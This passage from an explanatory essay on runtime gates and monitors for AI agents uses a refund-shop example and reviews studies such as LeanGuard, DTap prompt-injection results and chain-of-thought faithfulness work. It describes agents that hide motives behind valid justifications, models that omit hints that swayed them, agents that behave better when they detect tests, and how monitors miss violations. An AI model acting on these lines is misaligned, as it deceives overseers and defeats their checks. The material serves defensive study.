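Inserting actions can meet the 14-day duty. On day 13, the shop's program pays any approved refunds that are still unpaid. The agent still hasn't performed its duty, because the program has done it instead. This works because "pay 40 on order 17" leaves nothing to decide, but no simple program could insert a considerate answer to a complaint.

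For a duty like answering complaints, the gate can refuse to let the agent close a case until the customer has received an answer. The rule "no case closes without an answer" is a safety property. The agent may still write a poor answer or leave the case open forever. A timer can pass cases left open too long to a colleague, but a colleague has to read the answers to find the poor ones.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

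Many safety properties concern a series of actions, each acceptable alone. Liu Yanglet and colleagues give the example of an investment fund that may put at most 20% of its money into one industry and may raise that share by at most 10 percentage points per order. Three 10-point orders would each pass the per-order check, but together they would bring the share to 30%. Their other example is a database that a user may query at most five times in a given period.

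To enforce such a limit, the gate has to store enough information about past actions. Liu Yanglet and colleagues state that a certifier can only certify properties that its memory can distinguish. The gate must store two histories differently if some future series of actions would be acceptable after one but not the other. For a limit of five queries in total, it only needs a count from 0 to 5, which fits in three bits. For a limit of five queries in any hour, it needs the times of the last five queries to determine when the oldest stops counting towards the limit.

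Other rules depend on where information came from. FORGE records messages and tool calls as events in a graph. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor described by Palumbo and colleagues selects the part of the graph that led to the action. It adds facts about the action and the authenticated identity behind it, then passes everything to Soufflé, a Datalog engine. The action runs only if the rules yield "allow" and don't yield "deny". After a refusal, the agent receives either a trace of the reasons or a message.

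For the shop, rules of this kind might look like this:

```
depends(X, Y) ← comes_from(X, Y)
depends(X, Z) ← comes_from(X, Y), depends(Y, Z)
tainted(X)    ← depends(X, Y), outside_text(Y)
has_secret(X) ← depends(X, Y), customer_record(Y)
deny(X)       ← email(X), tainted(X), has_secret(X)
```

Suppose event 1 is a page from a supplier's website, event 2 is Ines's customer record, event 3 is a draft that the model wrote after reading both, and event 4 is an email containing the draft. Event 4 depends on events 1 and 2 through event 3. The rules mark it as both tainted and secret, so the gate blocks it. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues that works the same way, the monitor blocks the email before it is sent.

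Rules like these can block harmless actions. A language model's output may depend on anything it has read, so the graph has to record all of it as an influence on the output. The gate would refuse a harmless email to Ines about her own order if the agent had looked at the supplier's page first.

Santos-Grueiro reduces this problem with typed releases. A trusted program takes a value from untrusted text, checks it and clears it for one input only. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the file path input, but nothing in the log can fill the input that records a manager's approval. The shop could clear a product code from the supplier's page in the same way, and the rest of the page would never reach the model that writes to Ines.

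### Records that last longer than one run

A gate's memory also has to last as long as the period its rules cover. Suppose the shop allows three refunds per customer per month, and each conversation with a customer is a new run of the agent. If the gate restarts its count with each conversation, it will treat a customer's tenth refund of the month as the first.

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in agents that complete one task after another without supervision. They point out that many safeguards reset their records after every run. If a safeguard has an independent 5% chance of failing in each run, the chance of at least one failure passes one half after 14 runs (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

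More careful monitoring of each run doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues consider two series of runs, one harmful and one harmless, in which everything the monitor sees, from the first run to the last, has the same probabilities. They prove that the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both, because inputs with the same probabilities produce outputs with the same probabilities. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful series must also stop 90% of the harmless ones, however capable it is. To tell them apart, the monitor needs evidence from outside the runs, such as a ledger that records every refund to the customer.

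The researchers also warn against letting evidence fade. Some systems keep a risk score that shrinks after each uneventful run, and block certain actions while the score is above a threshold. If the score starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.7 after each uneventful run, it falls to 0.56 after one run and 0.39 after two. With a threshold of 0.5, the block then ends, although nobody has investigated the original problem. In a test with these values, a fading score blocked the unsafe action after one uneventful run but not after two or four, while a score that never faded blocked it every time.

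A score that never fades can block ordinary work. LoopHarness, built by Wu and colleagues, has no way to clear the score after an investigation, and in a test of this effect, goal completion across all tasks was 0%. They conclude that such systems need an explicit and authenticated way for someone to lift the block.

#### A limit on total damage

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how many unauthorised, irreversible actions an agent can take in total. Their system examines many actions only after they have run, so some get through. Some violations are visible to fixed rules, for example because an action lacks a valid permission. The system counts them and halts when the count reaches a budget B. Other violations look authorised, and only a language model acting as a judge might notice them. Let *m* be the largest number of irreversible actions in one round of work, and δ the smallest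 chance that the judge catches a hidden violation in a round that contains one. The expected total is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

The count is at most B − 1 when the system last decides to continue, and at most *m* more actions can follow before the next check, so the count never exceeds B + *m* − 1. Each round with a hidden violation ends the work with probability at least δ, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 1/δ, with at most *m* violations in each.

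With B = 5, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 10 actions, however long the agent works. With δ = 0.05, it is 46. The value of δ must hold after every possible history and against an adversary who knows the system, which testing on a list of known attacks cannot establish. The rest of the limit doesn't depend on the judge. A gate that applied the same fixed rules before each action would do better still, because it would refuse every visible violation. Hidden violations would remain, since by definition they comply with the operator's written policy.

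In the main experiment, the rate of unsafe outcomes was between 88.4% and 97.6% under the simpler systems and 0.1% under LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of the harmless target tasks. Each type of attack was designed to break a rule that one part of LoopHarness checks, so simpler systems without that part were likely to fail. The experiment also used only one random seed and one assignment of models. The results are good evidence that the parts work as intended, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of.

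### Secrets that no single history reveals

Some requirements compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose customers must not find out whether they have a fraud hold. The agent pays most refunds at once, but tells customers with a hold, such as Ines, "We will reply within two days." The message doesn't mention the hold, so a monitor that watches only Ines's case detects nothing wrong. But if everyone without a hold is paid at once, the message reveals that she has one.

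To detect the leak, the monitor would have to compare this history with another in which Ines has no hold. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on whole sets of histories. A monitor that watches one history and can only stop it can't enforce such a requirement exactly.

The shop can instead enforce a stricter rule that a single history can break. For example, it can forbid any reply that depends on the fraud team's records, using rules like those for tainted emails. This will block some harmless replies, and it can't remove the leak completely, because the refund decision also depends on the hold. The shop can make the delay less revealing by also delaying a random share of refunds to customers without a hold.

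The evidence for a verdict can contain secrets too. Liu Yanglet and colleagues note that a clean final answer may come from a process that exposed private data, so the certifier has to inspect the process and therefore sees the data. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. An outside auditor could confirm that an agent stayed within its five queries without seeing the customer records. They propose this as a research direction and haven't built it.

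### When the action is a program

The gate can predict what a refund call will do from its order number and amount. If the agent asks to run a script it has just written, the gate may not be able to predict the effect. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, not how its text looks.

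No gate can always predict whether a script will delete an order. For any program M that cannot delete orders itself, we can write a script that runs M and then deletes order 17. The script deletes an order if and only if M finishes. A gate that could always predict deletions could therefore always predict whether M finishes, and Turing's work shows that no procedure can do that for every program.

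The theorem rules out a perfect gate for all scripts, but the shop doesn't need one. It can accept only scripts that come with a proof, as Necula and Lee did with packet filters, or only scripts in a restricted language with no unlimited loops. Either way, it will refuse some harmless scripts.

The shop can also let the script run and stop it if it tries to delete an order. "The script never deletes an order" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it without predicting what the script will do. The shop can do this by running the script under a database account that has no permission to delete. Stopping a script halfway can leave a refund recorded for Ines, for example, but no email to tell her. If the script only changes the database, the shop can avoid this by running it as a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole.

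A transaction also lets the gate check the result before it becomes permanent. The script runs, the database lists the rows the script would change, and the gate applies its rules to that list. The gate needs a time limit, because the script may never finish. Santos-Grueiro treats changes to a company's code similarly. The gate approves an exact change to a particular version of the files, and the same edit to a different version needs a new approval.

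If the files contain the shop's own refund program, the gate can identify exactly which lines the agent has changed. But Rice's theorem again means that no checker can determine, for every possible program, what it will do when it runs.

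## Testing whether the stated reason controls the action

A binding gate can stop an agent from repaying Ines 60 on order 17, but it can't reveal why the agent wanted to repay her 40. Three claims about that refund are easy to confuse:

1. The refund had a valid justification.
2. The refund would not have run without one.
3. The justification states what moved the agent.

The checker establishes the first claim when it accepts the derivation, and the second claim is true if the gate is binding. Neither the checker nor the gate tests the third claim, which is about what happened inside the agent before it submitted anything.

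### An honest agent and a bribed one

Suppose one agent proposes a refund whenever the five conditions hold. Another has learned that customers who promise it a top rating usually give one, so it proposes refunds only for them. Ines promises a top rating when she asks for a refund of 40. Both agents submit the same facts and the same three-line derivation, ending in `may_refund(17, 40)`. Any deterministic checker that reads only the derivation and the facts, however sophisticated, must give both submissions the same verdict.

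The bribed agent hasn't lied, because every line of its derivation is true. The derivation has no place for the promise because the refund rule has no condition about ratings.

The two agents act differently with another customer, Omar, whose order 18 also meets all five conditions but who promises nothing. The honest agent refunds him. The bribed agent tells him it can't help, and the gate doesn't check this refusal because it involves no call to the refund tool. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes complying with a norm out of commitment to it from "mere conformance". Both agents conform in every payment they make, even though the bribed one refuses Omar.

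### McFadzean's first experiment

In the RSA-PoC (Reflective Sovereign Agent, Proof of Concept) experiments of January 2026, McFadzean set out to build an agent whose reasons affect its actions. The experiments use the mask design, which compiles each justification into a mask and hides the reasons from the selector. Each justification must name the beliefs and preferences it relies on, acknowledge any violations, and include a derivation in a decidable proof language, not just an explanation in ordinary language.

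McFadzean published the work himself, through what he calls the Axionic Agency Lab, and names ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. The detailed results here come from online study notes. *Axionic Agency Research* says their writer is "an AI studying the framework". *Axionic Papers* describes them as working notes and refers readers to the lab for the authoritative versions. The numbers therefore deserve more caution than those in a peer-reviewed paper with published code.

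In the first experiment, the agent repeatedly chose from ten actions. Tempting actions earned a high reward but violated its stored preferences, while safe actions earned less. McFadzean compared four conditions:

| Condition | Steps completed | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 100% | 500 |
| Gate working normally | 50 | 76% | 414 |
| Justifications scrambled | 1 | – | – |
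| Compiler bypassed | 50 | 100% | 500 |

Scrambling a justification broke its format and its references to beliefs and preferences, so it didn't compile and the agent halted at once. Bypassing the compiler made the agent behave as if it had no gate. McFadzean concludes that the justifications are "causally load-bearing". He calls the loss of 86 in reward the "Agency Tax".

The gate enforced the masks it received, but those masks permitted most of the violations, leaving the violation rate at 76%. The mask removed an available action on only 25 of the 50 steps, and on the other 25 the selector could take any tempting action. At least 13 of the 38 violations must therefore have happened on steps where the mask removed something but left another violating action available. The design also requires a justification to acknowledge violations, which is weaker than requiring the agent to avoid them.

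### Conflicts and predictions

The next version, in McFadzean's *Coherence Under Self-Conflict* (2026), produced a clearer result. On 60% of steps, every available action violated at least one preference. The compiler had a table of what each action would violate, so it could reject a false claim that a violation was unavoidable. The compiler also stopped the agent from switching its priorities back and forth between steps.

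The agent violated a preference on 60.0% of steps with the gate, the lowest rate possible, and on 72.4% without it. Unlike the first experiment's masks, these rules apparently prevented every avoidable violation.

McFadzean then required each justification to include a prediction of its own effects, including which actions it would allow and which violations would be unavoidable. A wrong prediction halted the agent. A deterministic program wrote justifications for 100 steps without a wrong prediction. A language model did much worse, completing none of five episodes in each of its first two runs, one in the third and four in the fourth.

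This test is stricter than asking for a plausible explanation, but it only measures whether the writer understands what its justification will do. The bribed agent can predict that perfectly well, and it submits the derivation because it expects the derivation to get Ines her 40.

### Taking parts away

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what depends on it. McFadzean counts the test as a success if the agent collapses without that part. If the agent still works fairly well, he concludes that the part was not essential to its agency.

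In *Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency* (2026), McFadzean removed, in turn, the derivation traces, the meaningful names in the language model's prompt, the agent's ability to record changes to its commitments, and the persistence of those records between episodes. Each removal caused what he calls "ontological collapse" in all five runs, each with a different random seed.

He repeated the tests on a 5×5 grid, where an agent could move in four directions, collect, deposit and stamp. Some of its rules contradicted each other, and the agent had to notice this and repair them. *Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)* (McFadzean, 2026) gives these results:

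| Part removed | Task success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Derivation traces | 0% |
| Recording changes to its rules | 5–10% |
| Keeping the changes between episodes | About 10% |
| Access to what the rules mean | 0% |

In the last test, arbitrary codes replaced the conditions and effects of every rule. The agent still learned which rule had applied and when, and it carried out actions without error. However, it never detected a contradiction, so it never repaired one and completed none of its 100 tasks. McFadzean infers that an agent of this kind can't discover conflicts between its rules just by encountering them.

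Most of these results follow closely from the design. The agent has to halt when its derivation is missing, and an immediate halt counts as collapse. If a task requires repairing the rules, an agent that can't read them or record a repair will fail.

McFadzean's test of recording shows only that recording is necessary to a system that has come to depend on it. He found that the previous version had run without recording any changes and had never used its recording channel, so removing the channel would have had no effect. He then connected the channel, disabled it and reported a collapse.

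A small deterministic environment is useful for checking that a design works as described. The experimenter can change one part and hold everything else constant, so any change in behaviour must come from that part. These experiments are evidence that a selector can obey a mask without seeing the reasons, and that a failed justification can reliably stop the agent. They are poor evidence about agents that read customers' emails, because the grid has no vague rules and nobody offering bribes. All five runs also used the same small system, so they don't count as five independent tests of the theory. McFadzean says the results don't establish that the design suits every architecture, copes with ambiguous norms or solves AI alignment.

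### Why removing the justification proves so little

*From Power to Agency* (2026), another of the study notes, gives McFadzean's definition of agency as causal dependence on reasons. Under this definition, an agent acts because of its justifications, and removing them prevents the actions.

Any gate that requires a justification makes the action depend on it, whatever the agent's real reason for acting. Deleting or scrambling the derivation stops the refund whether the agent is honest or bribed, so the shop can't use these tests to find out which agent it has.

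The bypass test is evidence against the idea that the commitments influenced the selector's choices. Once nothing enforced the commitments, violations returned to 100%. A selector influenced by the commitments would probably have followed some of them without a gate.

McFadzean could reasonably reply that the agent is the whole system, including the compiler, so bypassing the compiler removes part of the agent. His justifications also do more than the shop's derivations, because their content determines which actions remain. A different justification can lead to a different choice, and in that sense the reasons control the selector.

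Hiding the reasons from the selector stops them from influencing its choice, but it doesn't reveal why the component that writes the justifications chose those reasons. If that component favours customers who promise ratings, it can write a justification that leaves their refunds available.

### Changing one premise

A more informative test changes the facts and checks whether the agent's choice changes as its stated reason predicts. The shop can run the agent with simulated payments and no gate to see what it would do if nothing stopped it. If the derivation states the agent's real reasons, making one premise false should stop the agent from making the proposal, and removing Ines's promise should make no difference.

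The test has to vary the premise and the suspected motive together. Here are four agents that all repay Ines in the original case:

| The agent repays if | 18 days, promise | 18 days, no promise | 45 days, promise | 45 days, no promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions hold | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The customer promises a rating | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both are true | Yes | No | No | No |
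| Either is true | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With the gate on, nobody gets paid on day 45, so the payment records would be the same for an agent that follows the conditions and one that acts on either reason. The two agents differ only in what they try to do.

A language model's choices can vary between runs, so the tester should compare rates. Suppose that in 100 runs per column, the agent proposes a refund 100, 90, 30 and 0 times, in column order. On average, moving delivery from day 18 to day 45 reduces proposals by 80 percentage points (from 95% to 15%), and removing the promise reduces them by 20 points (from 65% to 45%). This agent mostly follows the deadline, but the promise also influences it, and the derivation omits the promise.

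In another test, the tester edits the reasoning while the agent is still working. After the agent writes that earlier refunds came to 30, the tester changes the number to 60 and lets the agent continue. Order 17 cost 80, so the agent should now offer no more than 20. If it still proposes 40, that line apparently did not influence the amount. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews similar experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. They found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed making a model unlearn a reasoning step, then checking whether its answer changes.

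These tests can only detect influences that someone thinks to vary. A capable agent may also recognise an artificial case and behave better than usual. Even a perfect test measures only the agent's general tendencies, so it can't prove why the agent made a particular payment to Ines.

### Agents built to act on reasons

Some researchers design the agent so that its reasons restrict its choices from the start. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water. If the robot enters a square on the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes them in. The robot learns its route by trial and error, but a separate module removes actions that conflict with its moral reasons.

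The module uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which each reason is a default rule, a kind of defeasible rule:

```
d1: someone is on the bridge  → wait
d2: someone is drowning       → rescue them
d1 < d2
```

The last line gives rescue priority. To apply the rules, the module looks for a "proper" set of rules, one that contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set. A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. It is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set. It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions contradict its own conclusion. It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority contradicts it.

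Suppose one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, so the robot can't both wait and attempt a rescue. Because d2 is triggered and defeats d1, and nothing defeats d2, the set containing only d2 is proper and the set containing only d1 is not. The robot must therefore attempt the rescue.

Without the priority, both sets would be proper and the robot would pick one at random. If it waited, a "moral judge" (a person or a program) would tell it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot would then learn to put rescue first.

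This design passes the changed-premise test by construction. If nobody is drowning, d2 doesn't apply and the robot has to wait for the person on the bridge. The same rules produce both the restriction and the explanation, so no separate component can add a better-sounding reason afterwards.

But the explanation covers only the restriction. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, waiting rules out moving down onto the bridge but leaves the robot free to go left, right or up, stay still, or try to pull someone out of the water. The learned program chooses among these, and "someone is on the bridge" doesn't explain why the robot went left.

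The robot also receives its facts as ready-made labels, and its designers specify which moves count as starting a rescue. An agent that reads emails has to work out such labels itself. If a language model decides whether Ines's kettle is faulty, her promised rating could influence that decision before any default rule applies.

Baum and colleagues left testing to later work. Dargasz (2025) built the first version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, using a program as the moral judge. In initial tests, the agent learned reasons from feedback and acted in accordance with them, but the tests also exposed limitations in the design and the program.

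Dargasz considers it arguably sound for such an agent to push one person off the bridge to rescue another. Many people would disagree, partly because the person pushed would then need rescuing too. An agent can act for exactly the reasons it states even when those reasons are bad.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Most current agents use language models, which have no such module. Many write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

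Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hint. These included appeals to the user's opinion and hints that involved exploiting the grading system. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. This is close to the bribe test, because the experimenter knows about the influence and the model has a chance to report it.

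Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, only 35.5% of influential consistency hints were acknowledged, and 53.9% of influential sycophancy hints, which tempt a model to agree with the user. Model family and training method predicted the rates better than size did. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young used as a template, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

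Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint, which appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it when they answer. The keyword search is weak evidence of suppression, since an answer may leave out the hint just because it is shorter. But a justification written for a gate resembles a final answer more than private thinking, so a shop shouldn't expect it to mention everything that influenced the action.

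These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The type of hint also matters. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The shop cannot learn from these figures how often its own agent would admit to favouring customers who promise ratings.

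Training may make the problem worse. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An agent rewarded in training for high customer ratings could similarly learn to favour customers who promise high ratings, without ever writing this down.

One remedy is to make the written reasoning produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT has a model translate a question into a Python or Datalog program, then runs the program to get the answer. The answer must therefore depend on the program, much as the refund verdict depends on the derivation. But the model still chooses how to translate the question, and a hint could influence that choice.

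Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully match what happens inside it. If an agent mentions the promise in half of the refunds it influences, someone who reads the reasoning for 100 of those refunds will find about 50 mentions, which is enough to start an investigation. Finding no mentions would be much weaker evidence that the agent is honest.

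### Preventing forbidden actions without knowing motives

A gate can stop a forbidden action without evidence of the agent's motives. If the bribed agent tries to repay Ines 60, its derivation fails at the same line as the honest agent's would. This is why Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantees hold for any agent. If the gate also required evidence of good motives, it would rely on tests with substantial error rates, so it might refuse valid refunds.

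*The Load-Bearing Parts of Agency* (2026), one of the study notes on McFadzean's work, describes compliance without agency as management rather than alignment. The shop needs this kind of management for a refund tool.

It doesn't help Omar, though, because the bribed agent broke no rule when it turned him away. The shop can solve this without investigating motives by making refunds mandatory for every eligible customer who asks. It can then let a policy engine approve those refunds automatically, or require each refusal to include a derivation showing which condition failed. Under the second option, the agent could not refuse order 18 because no such derivation exists for it.

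Motives matter more when the rules leave the agent a choice, such as which complaint to answer first. The rules may permit any order, so no derivation will show that the agent favours customers who promise a top rating. The shop can test for this by varying the promise in simulated cases before deployment and comparing customers' waiting times after it. If these customers hear back within an hour while similar complaints wait two days, the shop should investigate, even if every action passed the gate.

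## Measuring the effect on violations and useful work

To find out what the gate on its refund tool has changed, the shop needs to compare the agent's work with and without the gate. The number of refunds the gate refused is a poor guide, because some of those calls would have failed anyway and others should have gone through.

### What to count

| Measure | Example in the shop | How it can mislead |
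|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions executed | The agent repays 60 on order 17 | It falls to zero if the agent does nothing |
| Permitted actions refused | The gate refuses a valid refund of 40 | Someone other than the gate has to decide what was permitted |
| Tasks completed | Ines gets her 40 and a correct email | A task may only require a refusal |
| Recovery after refusal | The gate refuses 60, so the agent offers 50 | Some refused actions should never go through |
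| Delay and cost | Ines waits two seconds longer | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Breaches of the written policy that the rules miss | The agent invents a delivery date | Someone has to read the conversations |

A forbidden action should count as a violation only if it took effect. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a test of agents that have to learn an organisation's rules, logs requests the policy rejects but doesn't count them.

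Compliance and task completion need separate figures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran agents on business software in 2,640 trials where the task prohibited some action or change. The agents passed every check for forbidden behaviour in 91.2% of these trials, and most failures came from unfinished work.

Task success can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Many of the experiments below use τ²-bench, a simulated service desk where a language model plays the customer and the agent has a written policy and tools that change a database. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to act and others require it to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. A gate that refused every call could therefore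 get a respectable airline score with no violations.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, avoids this problem by sorting episodes by whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The four groups are required changes, missed changes, correct refusals and forbidden changes. The method is crude, since a refund on the wrong order would still count as a required change, but it separates useful work from correct refusals.

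Some tasks can't be done without violating the policy. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security rules, found a compliant solution for 82 tasks and none for seven others. Failure on those seven is due to the policy, whichever agent does the work.

### Zero violations by construction

A gate refuses every call that its rules forbid, so checking the executed calls against the same rules will find no violations, however bad the rules are. If the shop's rules mistakenly allowed refunds of 10,000, the violation count would still be zero.

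Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, compared their gate with two other safeguards, ToolSafe and Progent, on 1,390 τ²-bench episodes each. A call that broke LeanGuard's rules took effect in 2.0% of episodes with no safeguard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0.0% with LeanGuard. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their 0.0% "holds by construction". The other two safeguards weren't enforcing LeanGuard's rules, so these figures can't show which of the three is best.

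Checking that the violation count is zero is still a useful test of the software, because any other count would mean there is a bug or a way around the gate. Judging whether the gate enforces the right policy requires a separate standard.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a program that compiles a written policy into rules for a gate. They scored the results against a separate encoding of the policy. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data on the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The remaining violations show where the compiled rules fall short of the policy.

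The counts behind these percentages also show how many compliant changes remained. In the airline test, 234 of 353 changes broke the policy without the gate, and 3 of 116 did with it, so the number of compliant changes hardly moved, from 119 to 113. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the violation rate also fell sharply, from 86.9% to 7.1%, but compliant changes fell from 54 to 26.

### How LeanGuard decides

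LeanGuard is a policy engine written in Lean. The agent sends an ordinary tool call without a proof, and LeanGuard reads the relevant facts from the database and from its own record of earlier events. It allows the call if and only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no evaluation failed)

considering only the rules that apply to the call. The last condition makes the gate fail-closed. If a rule needs a missing field, such as `finalSale`, LeanGuard refuses the call, whereas Cedar skips the rule.

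Rules can refer to the past using three operators. PREVIOUS means that something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that a matching event occurred earlier, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some event. A rule writer can restrict each operator to a period of time, or to events about one customer, conversation or order.

For example, the shop could require that the amount has not changed SINCE the customer confirmed it. A program can check this by reading the history backwards and making sure it reaches the confirmation before any change of amount. If Ines confirms 40 and the agent then looks up the courier's record, the rule holds, but it fails if the agent instead changes the amount to 50.

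Sankar and colleagues use the same reversal in their main proof. The existing Lean library LeanLTL defines temporal logic for sequences that run forwards. With the newest event first, PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until". They prove that for every formula and every history, LeanGuard's evaluator returns "true" exactly when the reversed history satisfies the library's definition. They also extend the proof to the whole decision, including errors. Lean checks these proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they add no work to individual calls.

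The proof rules out an easily introduced kind of bug, such as mishandling one time window inside another, but it doesn't show that a rule matches the written policy. For τ²-bench, an AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. These rules cover only the parts of the policy that a program can enforce on tool calls.

### LeanGuard in customer service

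Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model attempted each task once without a gate, once with a gate that only reported that the call had not run, and once with a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
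| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| – retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| – airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| – telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Episodes flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The count of 33 forbidden calls is a minimum because the researchers found them by replaying recordings, which can't show whether the customer had consented. In the gated runs, LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed, so the true number of forbidden calls without the gate may be much higher.

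LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in all, but not every stop prevented a harmful action. In 534 cases the agent called a tool it had no permission to use, and nearly all of these were telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone. Faults in the software connecting LeanGuard to the benchmark caused another 72 stops. Only 153 stops were for actions that the policy ruled out altogether.

The fall in task success with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). With feedback, success fell by 1.8 percentage points on average, or about 25 fewer completed tasks out of 1,390. This fall could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the gate may still reduce success. The fall in retail was larger, at 7.9 points. In a further test with one model and four runs per task, retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible cause is a rule that allows only one modification per order, which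 is stricter than the benchmark's policy. Calls broke this rule 158 times, but the researchers didn't test how much it contributed to the loss.

#### What the model judge flagged

The judge, the largest of the five Qwen models, read each episode and looked for executed calls that broke the written policy, including parts the Lean rules leave out. LeanGuard had allowed every executed call in the gated episodes, so the 6.5% could in principle measure violations that the rules miss.

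The calls flagged by the judge reflect both gaps in the rules and errors by the judge. With feedback, the judge flagged 97 calls in 88 episodes. Of these, 38 were disagreements about consent where LeanGuard had a recorded confirmation. Another 22 depended on facts that the judge couldn't see, for example that a customer's phone was abroad when the agent switched on roaming. The Lean rules didn't cover the issues in 34 others, such as handing the customer to a human too early, and three calls changed nothing. Some of the consent disagreements exposed a real weakness. A language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, and in one case the approval it recorded left out the customer's payment limit.

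Judges also miss violations. In Im's study of 2,160 τ²-bench episodes, human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. The ordinary judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it could read, and a stronger model passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. The ordinary judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would not have exposed these misses.

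### Attacks on a read-only agent

DTap is a collection of ordinary tasks and attacks on agents. The malicious instruction comes from the user in a direct attack and from something the agent reads in an indirect one. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with feedback in seven of DTap's 14 areas. The agent could read the customer's records and public data, but had no permission to change anything.

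| Without gate → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven areas | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |

Most of the lost work resulted from the set-up. Agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks with the gate that they completed without it. In 992 of these, all medical, LeanGuard blocked the patient's registration, so the agent couldn't do the rest of the task. In another 810, the task required a booking, trade or other change that the agent didn't have permission to make. Only 103 failures began with missing information or a call whose effect LeanGuard couldn't determine.

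The success rate in telecom held because ordinary tasks there rarely require changes. In travel, the gate stopped every direct attack but also every ordinary task. A travel agency would have to let its agent make bookings, and some attacks might then succeed. Sankar and colleagues say that the read-only results overstate the protection a usable policy would give.

With LeanGuard in place, 289 attacks still succeeded. It allowed no call that changed anything in any of them, and no call at all in 158. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for passport details under a false pretext. In travel and customer service, the success rate of attacks judged only on the agent's reply fell from 41.0% to 30.2%. A gate on tool calls can't do much about such attacks, but a business could also require approval before the agent sends a message.

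The percentages also exclude episodes that received no verdict, often because the conversation was too long or the benchmark's judge failed. This removed 1,336 episodes run without the gate and 1,832 run with it, so the two groups don't contain exactly the same cases.

### After a refusal

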